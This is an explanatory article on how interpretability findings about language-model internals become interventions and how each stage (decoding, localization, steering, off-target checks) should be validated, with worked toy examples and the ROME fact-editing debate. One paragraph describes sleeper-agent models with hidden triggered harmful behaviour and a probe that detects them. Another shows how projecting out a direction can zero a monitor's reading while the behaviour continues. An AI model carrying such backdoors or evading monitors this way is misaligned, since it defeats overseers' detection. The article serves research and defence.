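# Separate validation stages for interventions derived from interpretability findings

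## How findings about a model's internals become interventions

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers take a trained model, usually a large language model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, record the numbers it computes while processing a text, and try to work out how those numbers produce what the model writes. Much of this work is observational, but a growing part is applied. Once researchers have found where and how a model represents a behaviour, such as refusing a request or giving in to a user who is wrong, they can act on that representation to strengthen or suppress the behaviour. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collect more than 200 papers on such methods in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*.

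An intervention built this way rests on four claims: that researchers can decode the behaviour from the model's internals, that they have located the components producing it, that intervening on those components changes the behaviour, and that the change harms nothing else. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true while the next is false.

### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a study of interpretability tools for non-experts, gives the example of "Colosseum", which takes up four tokens in one of Meta's Llama models. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple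 units called neurons, transforms the vector at each token separately. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations.

Layers in a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, do not replace the vector they receive. Each one computes an update and adds it. The vector at a given token after layer ℓ is therefore a plain sum:

h_ℓ = h_0 + (everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added)

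where h_0 is the vector for the token itself. This running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all layers exchange information through it. In small models it has hundreds of dimensions and in large ones tens of thousands, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. The additive structure matters for interventions, since a researcher can add a vector to the stream in the same way that a layer does.

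After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The model then turns the logits into probabilities, draws the next token from them, appends it to the text, and runs again.

Most of the tools below assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, given by a fixed vector v. The inner product of v with the activations then measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of v to the activations pushes the model towards it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and lists counterexamples such as concepts that lie along curved surfaces rather than straight lines.

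### Tools that read

The simplest reading tool is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to study individual layers. Researchers run labelled texts through the frozen model, save the activations at one layer, and train a small classifier to predict the labels from them. For a yes-or-no property, the probe computes a score w·h + b, where h is the activation vector and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Because w is a direction in activation space, researchers can later use it as a steering vector.

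The usual measure of a probe's quality is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe for medical emergencies scores five messages as follows.

| Message | Emergency? | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.9 |
| B | yes | 0.7 |
| C | yes | 0.4 |
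| D | no | 0.6 |
| E | no | 0.2 |

Pairing each of the three positives with each of the two negatives gives six pairs. A and B both score above D and E, while C scores above E but below D. The probe therefore orders five of the six pairs correctly, and its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A probe that scored at random would average 0.5, and a perfect one would reach 1.0. AUROC is calculated without a threshold, but someone has to choose one to act on the scores. A threshold of 0.5 on these messages would miss emergency C and raise a false alarm on D, so we can't tell from a high AUROC how many errors a detector will make in use.

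It also leaves open whether the probe has found anything special. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave normally until a trigger in the prompt switches on a hidden harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid's team built a detector without using the trigger. They took activations from short exchanges in which the assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous, and subtracted the mean for "no" from the mean for "yes". Scoring new prompts along the resulting direction gave an AUROC above 0.99. The team's explanation was that triggered and ordinary prompts lie so far apart in activation space that many directions would separate them. The direction can therefore serve as an alarm, but its accuracy is weak evidence that it drives the behaviour.

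The logit lens needs no training. It applies the unembedding matrix, which normally acts only on the last layer's output, to the residual stream at an earlier layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Lincroft and colleagues applied it to a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and at layer 20 on the token "Tower" it ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. The method relies on intermediate vectors having the same format as final ones, which is only roughly true. A token that ranks first at layer 10 may disappear from the list by the last layer, and later layers may use information that never appears as a top-ranked token.

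Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address a different difficulty. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, probably because a model packs more concepts into its activations than it has dimensions. An SAE is a separate small network that learns to rewrite the activations x as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here a holds the strengths of the dictionary entries, σ is a nonlinear function, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁. The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second, weighted by λ, penalizes the use of many entries at once. According to Zhang and colleagues, the dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the activations have dimensions. Each entry is an SAE feature, with its own direction and a strength on any given text. Researchers name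 a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, or by applying the logit lens to its direction. If the direction raises the scores of "Food" and "food", they call it a food feature. Such a label is a hypothesis about what the feature does. The reconstruction is also imperfect, so an analysis based on SAE features may miss part of what the model computes.

### Tools that intervene

To find out what a model uses, researchers change something inside it and watch the output. The bluntest method is ablation, which means replacing an activation with zero, or with its average over many texts, and checking whether the behaviour suffers. Ablation can serve as a diagnosis or as a fix, and it served as both in a study by Tang and colleagues (2024) that Zhang and colleagues describe. Tang and colleagues zeroed neurons that were active mainly on Chinese text, and the model then answered in English.

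The weakness of deleting activations is that they encode many things at once. The activations on "The Colosseum is in" encode a landmark, a question of location, and the fact that the text is English, and deleting them may disturb any of these. Activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another, is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure roughly as follows.

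1. Choose two prompts that differ only in the respect under study, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the activations at one chosen place with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat for every place of interest.

Researchers often measure a patch's effect by the difference between two logits. Suppose the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome" is 5 in the Louvre run and −5 in the Colosseum run, and the patch raises it from −5 to 1. The patch has covered 6 of the 10 points between the two runs, a recovery of 0.6. Because everything the prompts have in common, including the language and the type of question, stays constant, the result concerns only the landmark and is not evidence about other kinds of prompts.

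Copying activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether they are necessary for it, and the two tests can disagree. If a behaviour needs two components together, breaking either one destroys it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either component is enough on its own, the behaviour survives when one is broken. This second situation occurs in real models, in which backup components compensate when a researcher disables the main one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up about 70% of the lost contribution, so an important component looked much less important than it was. Patching one place at a time also misses some effects that depend on several components jointly, and *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) works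 out this limitation exactly for idealized cases.

Steering changes activations with the aim of changing behaviour, and it is the intervention that recurs most often in the cases to come. Its usual form is

h′ = h + αv

where h is the residual stream at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector, and α is the steering strength. The most common recipe for v is a difference of means: average the activations over texts that show the wanted behaviour, average them over texts that show its opposite, and subtract the second average from the first. In a toy model with two dimensions, averages of (2, 5) and (4, 1) give v = (−2, 4). Applied to h = (4, 2) at α = 0.5, steering yields (3, 4). Since the size of the push depends on the length of v as well as on α, a strength of 0.5 in one study is not comparable with 0.5 in another.

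Barez and colleagues illustrate the recipe with a medical chatbot that tells a patient to go to hospital after a fainting spell and then backs down when the patient blames stress. Researchers write pairs of statements, one holding to an assessment under pressure and one abandoning it to please the user, and take the difference of their mean activations at one layer. They add the result to the residual stream at every step while the chatbot writes. Two variants of steering are also common. In one, v comes from SAE features, as a weighted sum of the features that are more active on the wanted texts. In the other, which serves to suppress a behaviour, researchers subtract from h whatever part of it lies along v:

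h′ = h − ((h·v)/(v·v)) v

After that step, the reading along v is exactly zero. Similarly, adding αv raises the score of any probe whose weights point the same way as v. Both results follow from the algebra, so only the model's output, and not a shifted probe score, can show whether an intervention has worked.

All of these changes vanish when the intervention stops. Editing weights makes a lasting change, because the weights are the fixed numbers that training produced and that every run uses. The best-known method is ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, which Meng and colleagues published in 2022. It begins with a form of patching called causal tracing. To find where a model stores the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, one adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" until the model loses the answer, then restores the original activations one place at a time and notes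 which restoration brings "Seattle" back. The strongest effects appeared in MLPs at the tokens of the subject's name. ROME then alters one weight matrix W in such an MLP. In simplified form the new matrix is W + ukᵀ, where k is the pattern of activations that stands for the Space Needle and u is the correction to the output. For any input x,

(W + ukᵀ)x = Wx + u(k·x)

so the edit acts in proportion to how much x resembles k, and inputs with no component along k pass through unchanged. How specific the edit is in practice depends on how many other inputs do overlap with k.

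Other methods retrain a chosen subset of the weights. Zhang and colleagues write the objective as the sum of two losses, one to change the target behaviour and one to preserve other behaviour. They rate this family of methods highest among those they compare, both for strength and for having few side effects, but it takes much more computation than steering.

### From finding to fix

Together, the tools form what Barez and colleagues call an established pipeline. Zhang and colleagues named their survey after it, using "locate" for diagnosis and "steer" for every kind of intervention. Detection usually comes first, since a probe takes little enough compute to try on every layer, while patching needs a separate run for each place tested. Each later step relies on the previous step's result and on an assumption that comes with it.

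| Step | Question | Usual tools | Assumption behind moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Can one read the property off the activations? | Probes, logit lens, SAE features | The model uses the information where it is easiest to read |
| Locate | Which components or directions produce the behaviour? | Ablation, activation patching | The place that produces the behaviour is also a good place to change it |
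| Intervene | Does acting there change the behaviour? | Steering, ablation, weight editing | The component or direction serves little else, and new inputs resemble the test inputs |

On the first of these assumptions, Zhang and colleagues rate the causal strength of probing as weak and of patching and ablation as strong. They recommend using probes to draw up a shortlist and causal tests to check it. On the second, they warn that editing the wrong subset of weights may fall short of the intended effect, move the behaviour elsewhere in the model, or have brittle side effects.

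In practice, the middle step, localization, is often simplified. Barez and colleagues note that for steering vectors it usually means searching for the layer and token position at which the vector works best. Arditi and colleagues (2024) chose their refusal direction this way. The search is sensible engineering, but it selects the location where the intervention scored highest, so its result is not independent evidence that the behaviour originates there.

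The last assumption is that the vector will also work outside the experiment. A difference of means contains everything that distinguishes the two sets of texts. If the firm statements in the chatbot example were also longer or more formal than the yielding ones, the vector would include length and formality, and steering would affect those too. Barez and colleagues report that steering vectors often lose much of their effect on tasks closely related to the one they were derived from, and they advise against relying on steering alone as a safety measure.

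## The four stages and the evidence each needs

Interpretability research has no common rule for when a finding is good enough to act on. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) points out that researchers routinely combine probes, patching and ablation without an agreed protocol for validating the result. Several groups have proposed parts of such a protocol, and the standard in the table below puts those parts together. No standards body or research community has adopted this combined standard.

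| Stage | Question | Quantity estimated | Controls required | What a pass supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Can one predict the property from the activations? | How far the activations h change the probability of the property y, as accuracy or AUROC on held-out texts | Control task; texts that differ from the training texts | The property is readable at this layer | The model uses it, or computes it here |
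| Localization | Which components does the behaviour depend on? | Change in the behaviour when one removes or restores a component | Removing equally many random directions; patches from matched prompts | The behaviour depends on this component on these prompts | This is the only such component, or the best place to intervene |
| Steering | Does acting there change the behaviour as intended? | Probability of y when the experimenter sets h, at several steering strengths | Random direction of equal length; inputs not used to build the vector | This intervention changes the behaviour under the tested conditions | The direction is the model's own representation of the concept |
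| Off-target check | What else changes? | Change in other behaviours, next to the intended change | Vectors for neighbouring targets; unrelated tasks; a margin fixed in advance | Any harm to the measured behaviours is below the margin | Unmeasured behaviours are unharmed |

Localization and steering share tools such as ablation, but localization claims are about how the unmodified model produces a behaviour, while steering claims are about what the model does after it is modified.

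### Observing and intervening

The difference between decoding and the other stages is an old one in statistics. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe it with computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose rungs, from lowest to highest, are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one.

The running example is refusal. Let y be 1 if the model refuses a prompt and 0 if it complies, and let h be its activations at one layer. On the first rung, researchers label a set of prompts and check whether h helps predict y, that is, whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). If it does, refusal is decodable from that layer. This doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer may represent something else that affects h and y by separate routes.

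On the second rung, the experimenter replaces the activations with chosen values h̃ and lets the rest of the computation run. Pearl writes the resulting probability as p(y | do(h := h̃)), where "do" marks a value that was set rather than observed. If this probability differs from p(y), intervening at that layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. Other mechanisms may also affect refusal, and the effect may not hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

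The third rung concerns questions about a single case, such as what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded. Answering such a question requires assumptions about everything that stays fixed in that run. Joshi and colleagues argue that most counterfactual claims in interpretability rest on evidence from the second rung. In the four-stage standard, decoding belongs to the first rung and the other three stages belong to the second.

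Published papers often don't keep these stages distinct. Joshi and colleagues compared wording with evidence for 185 claims from 50 papers, and in 53.5% of them the wording could suggest more than the method had established. A typical case is a probing result reported as "the model encodes X". The figure is rough, because it drops to 47% if one excuses conventional phrases such as "the circuit", and because language models did most of the annotation, with only moderate agreement among them. It also measures how readers might interpret a sentence, not whether the underlying results are correct.

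### A model with two activations

A toy model shows how an intervention can pass some stages and fail others. Suppose a model has only two activations, a and b. Activation b is 1 on half of all texts and −1 on the other half. Activation a is always a copy of b, but no later part of the model reads it. The model answers "yes" if b is positive and "no" if b is negative. Its tone is also warm if b is positive and curt if b is negative. The table shows what happens on one text where both activations start at −1.

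| Intervention | (a, b) afterwards | Answer | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, −1) | no | curt |
| Add 2 to a | (1, −1) | no | curt |
| Add 2 to b | (−1, 1) | yes | warm |

A probe that reads a predicts every answer correctly, with an AUROC of 1.0. In Pearl's notation, p(yes | a = 1) is 1. But p(yes | do(a := 1)) is 0.5, because setting a doesn't affect the output and the model still outputs yes for half of the texts. For b, both probabilities are 1.

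Activation a passes decoding but fails localization and steering. Activation b passes all three but fails the off-target check, because pushing b to change the answer also changes the tone. A monitoring alarm connected to a would also miss the change, since a stays at −1 after someone pushes b to 1.

The two activations are equal on every text the unmodified model processes, so telling them apart requires an intervention rather than a larger dataset or a better probe.

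### Controls for decoding

Even the claim that a property is readable needs a control, since a probe with enough capacity can learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also created a control task with the same number of labels, 45. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence, so "run" might always be label 17. Because these labels are unrelated to grammar, a probe can learn them only by memorizing each word's label.

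Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe reached 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task's random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% on parts of speech but also 92.8% on the random labels, a selectivity of 4.5. Its high accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence about ELMo, because it could have come largely from memorizing. Linear probes were also slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer but more selective on its second, so the choice of measure affects where a property seems clearest.

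The control task determines how informative selectivity is. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a fixed random label doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in the next, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorization.

Researchers can instead design the control to test for the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this approach for probes that predict whether an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will lead to recovery when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main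 analysis beat it, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other.

A good score on held-out texts may also depend on a coincidence in the dataset. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, uses the term "weak decodability" when a probe succeeds on data similar to its training data. Strong decodability requires the same probe to keep working, without retraining, after researchers alter the inputs that determine the property. An intervention meant for real users should use a detector that has passed something like the stronger test.

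### Controls for localization

The next question is whether the model uses what the probe has found. Finding the layer where a property is easiest to read doesn't answer it. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), researchers put a cue into the prompt and could reconstruct it best at layer 3, because an early layer has hardly transformed the cue's tokens. This result was no evidence that the model used the cue there.

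Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing the property instead. They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it used from the activations, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well the model, BERT (a language model from 2018), could still predict words in a text.

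Coarse part-of-speech tags were readable with 92% accuracy, and removing them lowered BERT's word prediction from 94% to 62%. Since deleting anything might do damage, Elazar and colleagues also removed equally many random directions, which lowered it only to 90%. BERT evidently relied on the tags. The beginnings of phrases were readable too, with 85% accuracy against 59% for guessing, but removing them did no harm at all. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used this information in earlier layers and no longer needed it at the point they tested. (Joshi and colleagues cite the study as finding that part-of-speech information hardly mattered, which is the reverse of its result.)

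A second control tests whether the deletion removed more than the intended information. Elazar and colleagues gave the deleted labels back to the model as an extra input and retrained its final step. Word prediction recovered fully for coarse parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so deleting grammatical relations had also removed other information.

Activation patching can mislead in a different way when researchers patch a single direction and leave the rest of a component alone. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with some linear algebra, and a variant of the toy model is enough to follow it. Let the first activation, a, be 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, with nothing downstream reading it. Let the second, d, be 0 on both prompts, but suppose that a positive d would switch the answer. The model's actual computation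 runs elsewhere. Now patch from A into B along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2:

- the reading along v is 1/√2 on A and −1/√2 on B, a difference of √2;
- adding √2·v to B's activations (−1, 0) gives (0, 1).

The patch pushes d up to 1, and the answer switches. v appears to carry the information, although the model never used d on either prompt. Makelov and colleagues call d a dormant direction. They found a real case in a task where a language model must work out which of two people receives an object. A direction in one MLP layer seemed to encode the order of the names, though earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task.

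A simple check in the toy case is to patch both activations in full, which changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0) and leaves the answer unchanged. If patching part of a component has an effect that patching the whole component does not, researchers should suspect a dormant route. Makelov and colleagues also argue that patching directions in the residual stream is less prone to the illusion than patching them inside MLP layers.

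Even sound evidence of dependence says little about what a component does. Quirke tested this for attention heads in three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using short problems such as adding and subtracting clock times. He put four questions to the heads:

1. Necessity: does switching the head off damage the task?
2. Decodability: can a probe read the task from the head's output?
3. Repair: does restoring the head's original output in the same prompt undo the damage?
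4. Transfer: does moving its output into a prompt that asks for a different computation make the model perform the original one?

In Alibaba's Qwen2.5, switching off five selected heads reduced the probability of the right answer to clock-time problems by a factor of about 6.5, compared with at most 1.6 for other kinds of problem. Probes could decode the type of task from the heads, and restoring the leading head on the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage. These results did not establish that the head makes the model add. When Quirke moved its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the sum rose by 1.21, but it rose by 1.34 when he took the output from another subtraction prompt. The head had carried over something general about the context. Without the second measurement, the first would have looked like a successful transfer of addition.

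Eight heads and groups of heads passed the repair test on the prompt's tokens, but none transferred cleanly. The transfer test may not be sensitive enough to be conclusive, because it required overriding an explicit instruction. Even a task vector known to work couldn't do that, although it raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open. The full set of controls also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. Showing that the behaviour depends on a component is enough for the localization stage, but a claim that the component "performs addition" would need a successful transfer.

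### Controls for steering

According to the deep learning theory textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), ablation suggests that a feature is necessary on some distribution of inputs, and steering suggests that it is sufficient in some context. A steering result alone therefore doesn't show whether the feature is necessary.

This matters for probes that serve as safety monitors. If the probe's direction is what drives the behaviour, then projecting that direction out of the activations should reduce the behaviour. A small calculation shows how a direction can pass the steering test and fail this one. Let h = (c, b), where b drives the behaviour and c measures how formal the text is. If the positive examples were also much more formal than the negative ones, the difference of means might be v = (3, 1). Adding v raises b by 1, so steering works. Now take an informal text that shows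 the behaviour, with h = (0, 1). Projecting out v gives

h′ = (0, 1) − (1/10)(3, 1) = (−0.3, 0.9)

The projection guarantees that the probe now reads zero, but b has lost only a tenth of its value and the behaviour continues. Someone who checked only the probe would think the problem was solved. A failed necessity check is also inconclusive, because backup components may compensate for what the projection removed.

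A steering experiment needs random directions of the same length for comparison, because a large enough push in any direction disturbs a model. It also needs to test more than one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, recommend testing single features, sets of features and matched random directions, each across a range of strengths. In Qwen3, steering with features labelled as disclaimers about being an AI produced a contemplative voice at some settings. The label described when the features were active but missed part of what they did. As a side effect, suppressing three features together reduced the model's answers on unrelated tasks to placeholder text, although suppressing any one of them at the same strength left those tasks intact.

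When steering with SAE features, replacing the activations with an edited reconstruction also discards whatever the SAE missed, so the measured effect mixes the edit with reconstruction error. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, recommends keeping the original activations and adding only the change in the features' contribution.

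### Controls for off-target effects

*RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for interpretability methods, scores both the intended and the unintended effects of an intervention. Suppose researchers use a method to find where a model seems to represent a city's country. To test the result, they swap that part of the activations between two cities. The Cause score is the share of cases in which the model's answer about the country changes to match, and the Isolation score is the share in which its answers about other attributes, such as the language, stay the same. The overall score is a weighted average of the two. A perfect score may be impossible, because a model can entangle two attributes so closely that no feature separates them. In the toy model, for example, pushing b has a Cause score of 1 for the answer but an Isolation score of 0 for the tone, and there is no better place to push.

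Choosing what else to measure is the hard part. An easy first check is whether the model still produces sensible output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) counted how many replies were still a valid "true" or "false" after an ablation, and measured how much the ablation shifted next-token probabilities overall. Such checks rule out gross damage but can easily miss a narrow side effect.

Random vectors cannot show whether a steering vector is specific to one behaviour or also produces neighbouring ones, so this needs a separate control. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, built one vector to make a model reason like a Kantian, who judges an act by the rule it follows, and another to make it reason like a utilitarian, who judges an act by the welfare it produces. A separate model scored every answer from 0 to 1 on both frameworks.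 Xu and Sun tested whether each vector raised its own framework's score by at least 1/12 more than the other vector did, a margin they set in advance.

Ordinary instructions, the positive control, separated the frameworks by at least three quarters of a point. With the vectors, the separation stayed below the margin in three models for every tested combination of recipe and positive strength, and some pairs of opposing vectors produced identical answers. The two vectors shared most of their direction, which apparently acted as a general request to apply some ethical framework. Only 5 to 8% of their squared length came from the difference between them. In a comparison with random vectors, this general effect could have been mistaken for an effect specific to the Kantian vector.

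Weak steering may explain part of the result, since on the new test situations none of the vectors met the separate requirement for a useful effect. However, both vectors still moved the two scores in the same direction at twice their natural length. Xu and Sun separated optimistic and pessimistic tones better, with vectors that overlapped much less, so the problem does not affect all steering equally.

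### Separate claims in no fixed order

The stages can be run in sequence, with only the candidates that pass one stage going on to the next. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a physics study, does this with SAE features. A feature must first correlate with a concept, then pass matched controls on fresh data, before the researchers test whether it has a causal effect. This saves work when there are thousands of candidates, but it would discard any feature that is hard to interpret, even if it is easy to steer with.

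Such features exist. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on a small artificial model with known true features and ranked four tests of an SAE feature by how much each establishes.

| Test | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The feature's direction matches that of the concept | The dictionary contains a vector pointing the right way | Whether the feature is ever active |
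| The feature is active when the concept is present | It responds to the concept | Whether it also responds to much else |
| Switching it off affects the concept and little else | A monitor that reads the feature can detect the concept | Whether pushing it works |
| Pushing it affects the concept and little else | Steering with it works | Whether reading it works |

The first test, which is the usual one in the field, passed some features that never became active when their concept was present. The paper's headline figure for these is 77% (17 of 22 features) in a deliberately degraded SAE. That overstates the problem, since only about a tenth of the features in that SAE had matched well enough to pass the first test. In a rerun with stricter control of randomness, 3 of the 18 features that passed in a degraded SAE were never active, as were 2 of the 22 that passed in a good one.

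Those two are interesting because their directions matched almost perfectly. The artificial model had stored two concepts in opposite directions on one axis, and the SAE had learned a single feature for the whole axis. An SAE feature can only be active with a positive strength, so it was active for one concept and inactive for the other. Yet when Bal pushed it in the negative direction, the undetected concept's output rose by 203 and 310 times the average change in the other outputs. The feature could therefore steer strongly towards a concept it could not detect. This evidence comes from a very small model, and a first trial on GPT-2 had only seven matching features, one of which was never active. Still, a single clear case is enough as a counterexample to a fixed order. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports something similar in full-sized language models, where vectors steer towards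 answers that the logit lens cannot read.

Which stages matter depends on what the finding is for. Bal recommends validating a feature the way it will be used, by reading it for a monitor or changing it for a steering tool, and repeating the validation whenever someone retrains the SAE. An explanation of how the model works needs localization, but a steering tool may not. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a feature can remain useful for control even when the account of its mechanism is wrong. Any intervention that reaches users needs the off-target check, because it can do harm however well researchers understand it.

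A failure also needs evidence. If a steering vector has no measurable effect, the experiment may have been too weak to detect one. A positive control, such as Xu and Sun's instructions, helps to distinguish an ineffective vector from a weak experiment. A stage counts as neither passed nor failed if nobody has tested it or if the experiment could not have shown an effect.

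## Editing stored facts: location does not predict where edits work

Research on factual knowledge made the difference between locating a behaviour and knowing where to change it widely known. In 2022, researchers traced facts to particular layers of a language model, rewrote them there, and took the edits' success as confirmation that they had found the right place. A year later, a second group showed that such edits worked about as well for facts that the same tracing method located in other layers.

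### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed causal tracing and applied it to 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. As in the Space Needle example earlier, they obscured the subject with noise, restored the original activations one layer and token at a time, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. The noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this recovery came from the MLPs, whose contribution at that token peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They hypothesized that MLPs in the middle layers act as a lookup table that takes in a subject and outputs facts about it.

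ROME, which rewrites one weight matrix W in one such MLP, was a test of this hypothesis. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it takes the subject's pattern of activations k and searches for a value v, an output that makes the model answer "Paris" while changing as little as possible what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a". The new matrix is

Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying the edited matrix by k gives exactly v, so the lookup now returns Paris. The matrix C, which the simplified formula left out, records which patterns are common in ordinary text, and its inverse reduces the edit's effect on them. Suppose k = (1, 1) and the first coordinate is usually large, so that C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. An unrelated input (1, 0) then receives 0.2 of the correction, compared with 0.5 without C.

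To evaluate edits, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert. An edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. The neighbour column covers similar subjects for which the old answer is still right, such as other landmarks in Seattle.

| GPT-2 XL | New answer preferred | Also when reworded | Neighbours keep the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
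| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Meng and colleagues also tried the edit at each layer and token. It worked best in the middle layers on the subject's last token, the region causal tracing had identified, and they concluded that they understood where facts are stored. But they had compared averages over many facts, which can agree even if tracing results and edit success are unrelated for any single fact.

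### Testing the match fact by fact

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) made the comparison separately for each of 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. ROME and its successor MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers, edit GPT-J within layers 4 to 9. For many of the facts, the trace peaked outside that range, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

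Hase and colleagues edited each fact at nine layers. They measured success as the share of the possible gain that an edit achieved, so raising the new answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99. They put the tracing effect on a similar scale, where 1 means that restoring the activations around a layer fully recovered the original answer. If facts were easiest to change where they are stored, a stronger tracing effect at a layer should go with a more successful edit there. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero.

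The main analysis used regression to compare how well the layer edited and the strength of the fact's trace at that layer predict the edit's success. An invented example shows how one can predict success when the other doesn't.

| Fact | Layer edited | Tracing effect there | Edit success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| A | 28 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B | 6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B | 28 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

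Here the layer predicts success perfectly, so it explains 100% of the variance in the scores. The trace explains none of it, since a strong trace goes with success for fact A and failure for fact B. In the real data for ROME, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the trace raised this only to 94.8%.

That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, layer 28, so the failures there presumably produced most of the variance and left little for the trace to explain. Hase and colleagues' other experiments are better evidence. They added MEMIT and two versions of fine-tuning, one on a single layer and one on five. Besides inserting a false fact, they erased a true one, strengthened a true one, made the model give the answer it had given under noise, and forced it to give the true answer despite the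 noise. Across these experiments, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left plenty for the trace to explain, but it accounted for at most a further 3.2%.

Once an engineer knows which layer an edit will target, knowing where causal tracing locates the fact hardly helps predict whether the edit will work. The choice of layer still matters, and it predicted success far better than the tracing results did. The figure does not measure how accurate causal tracing is. Even when the edit had to force the true answer under noise, the task most like tracing, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

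The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and for a localization method that sets activations to zero. But all the tests used short English prompts about simple facts, and Hase and colleagues warn against assuming it holds for larger models or other kinds of knowledge.

### Why both findings can be true

Causal tracing measures where information about the answer is present while the model runs. An edit only has to change the model's final output, and it can do so at many layers because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose layer 16 adds 5 to the score of "Seattle" relative to "Paris", and no other layer contributes. Tracing will correctly identify layer 16. If an edit makes layer 6 add −12 instead of 0, the total becomes −7 and the model answers "Paris", although layer 16 still stores the original fact.

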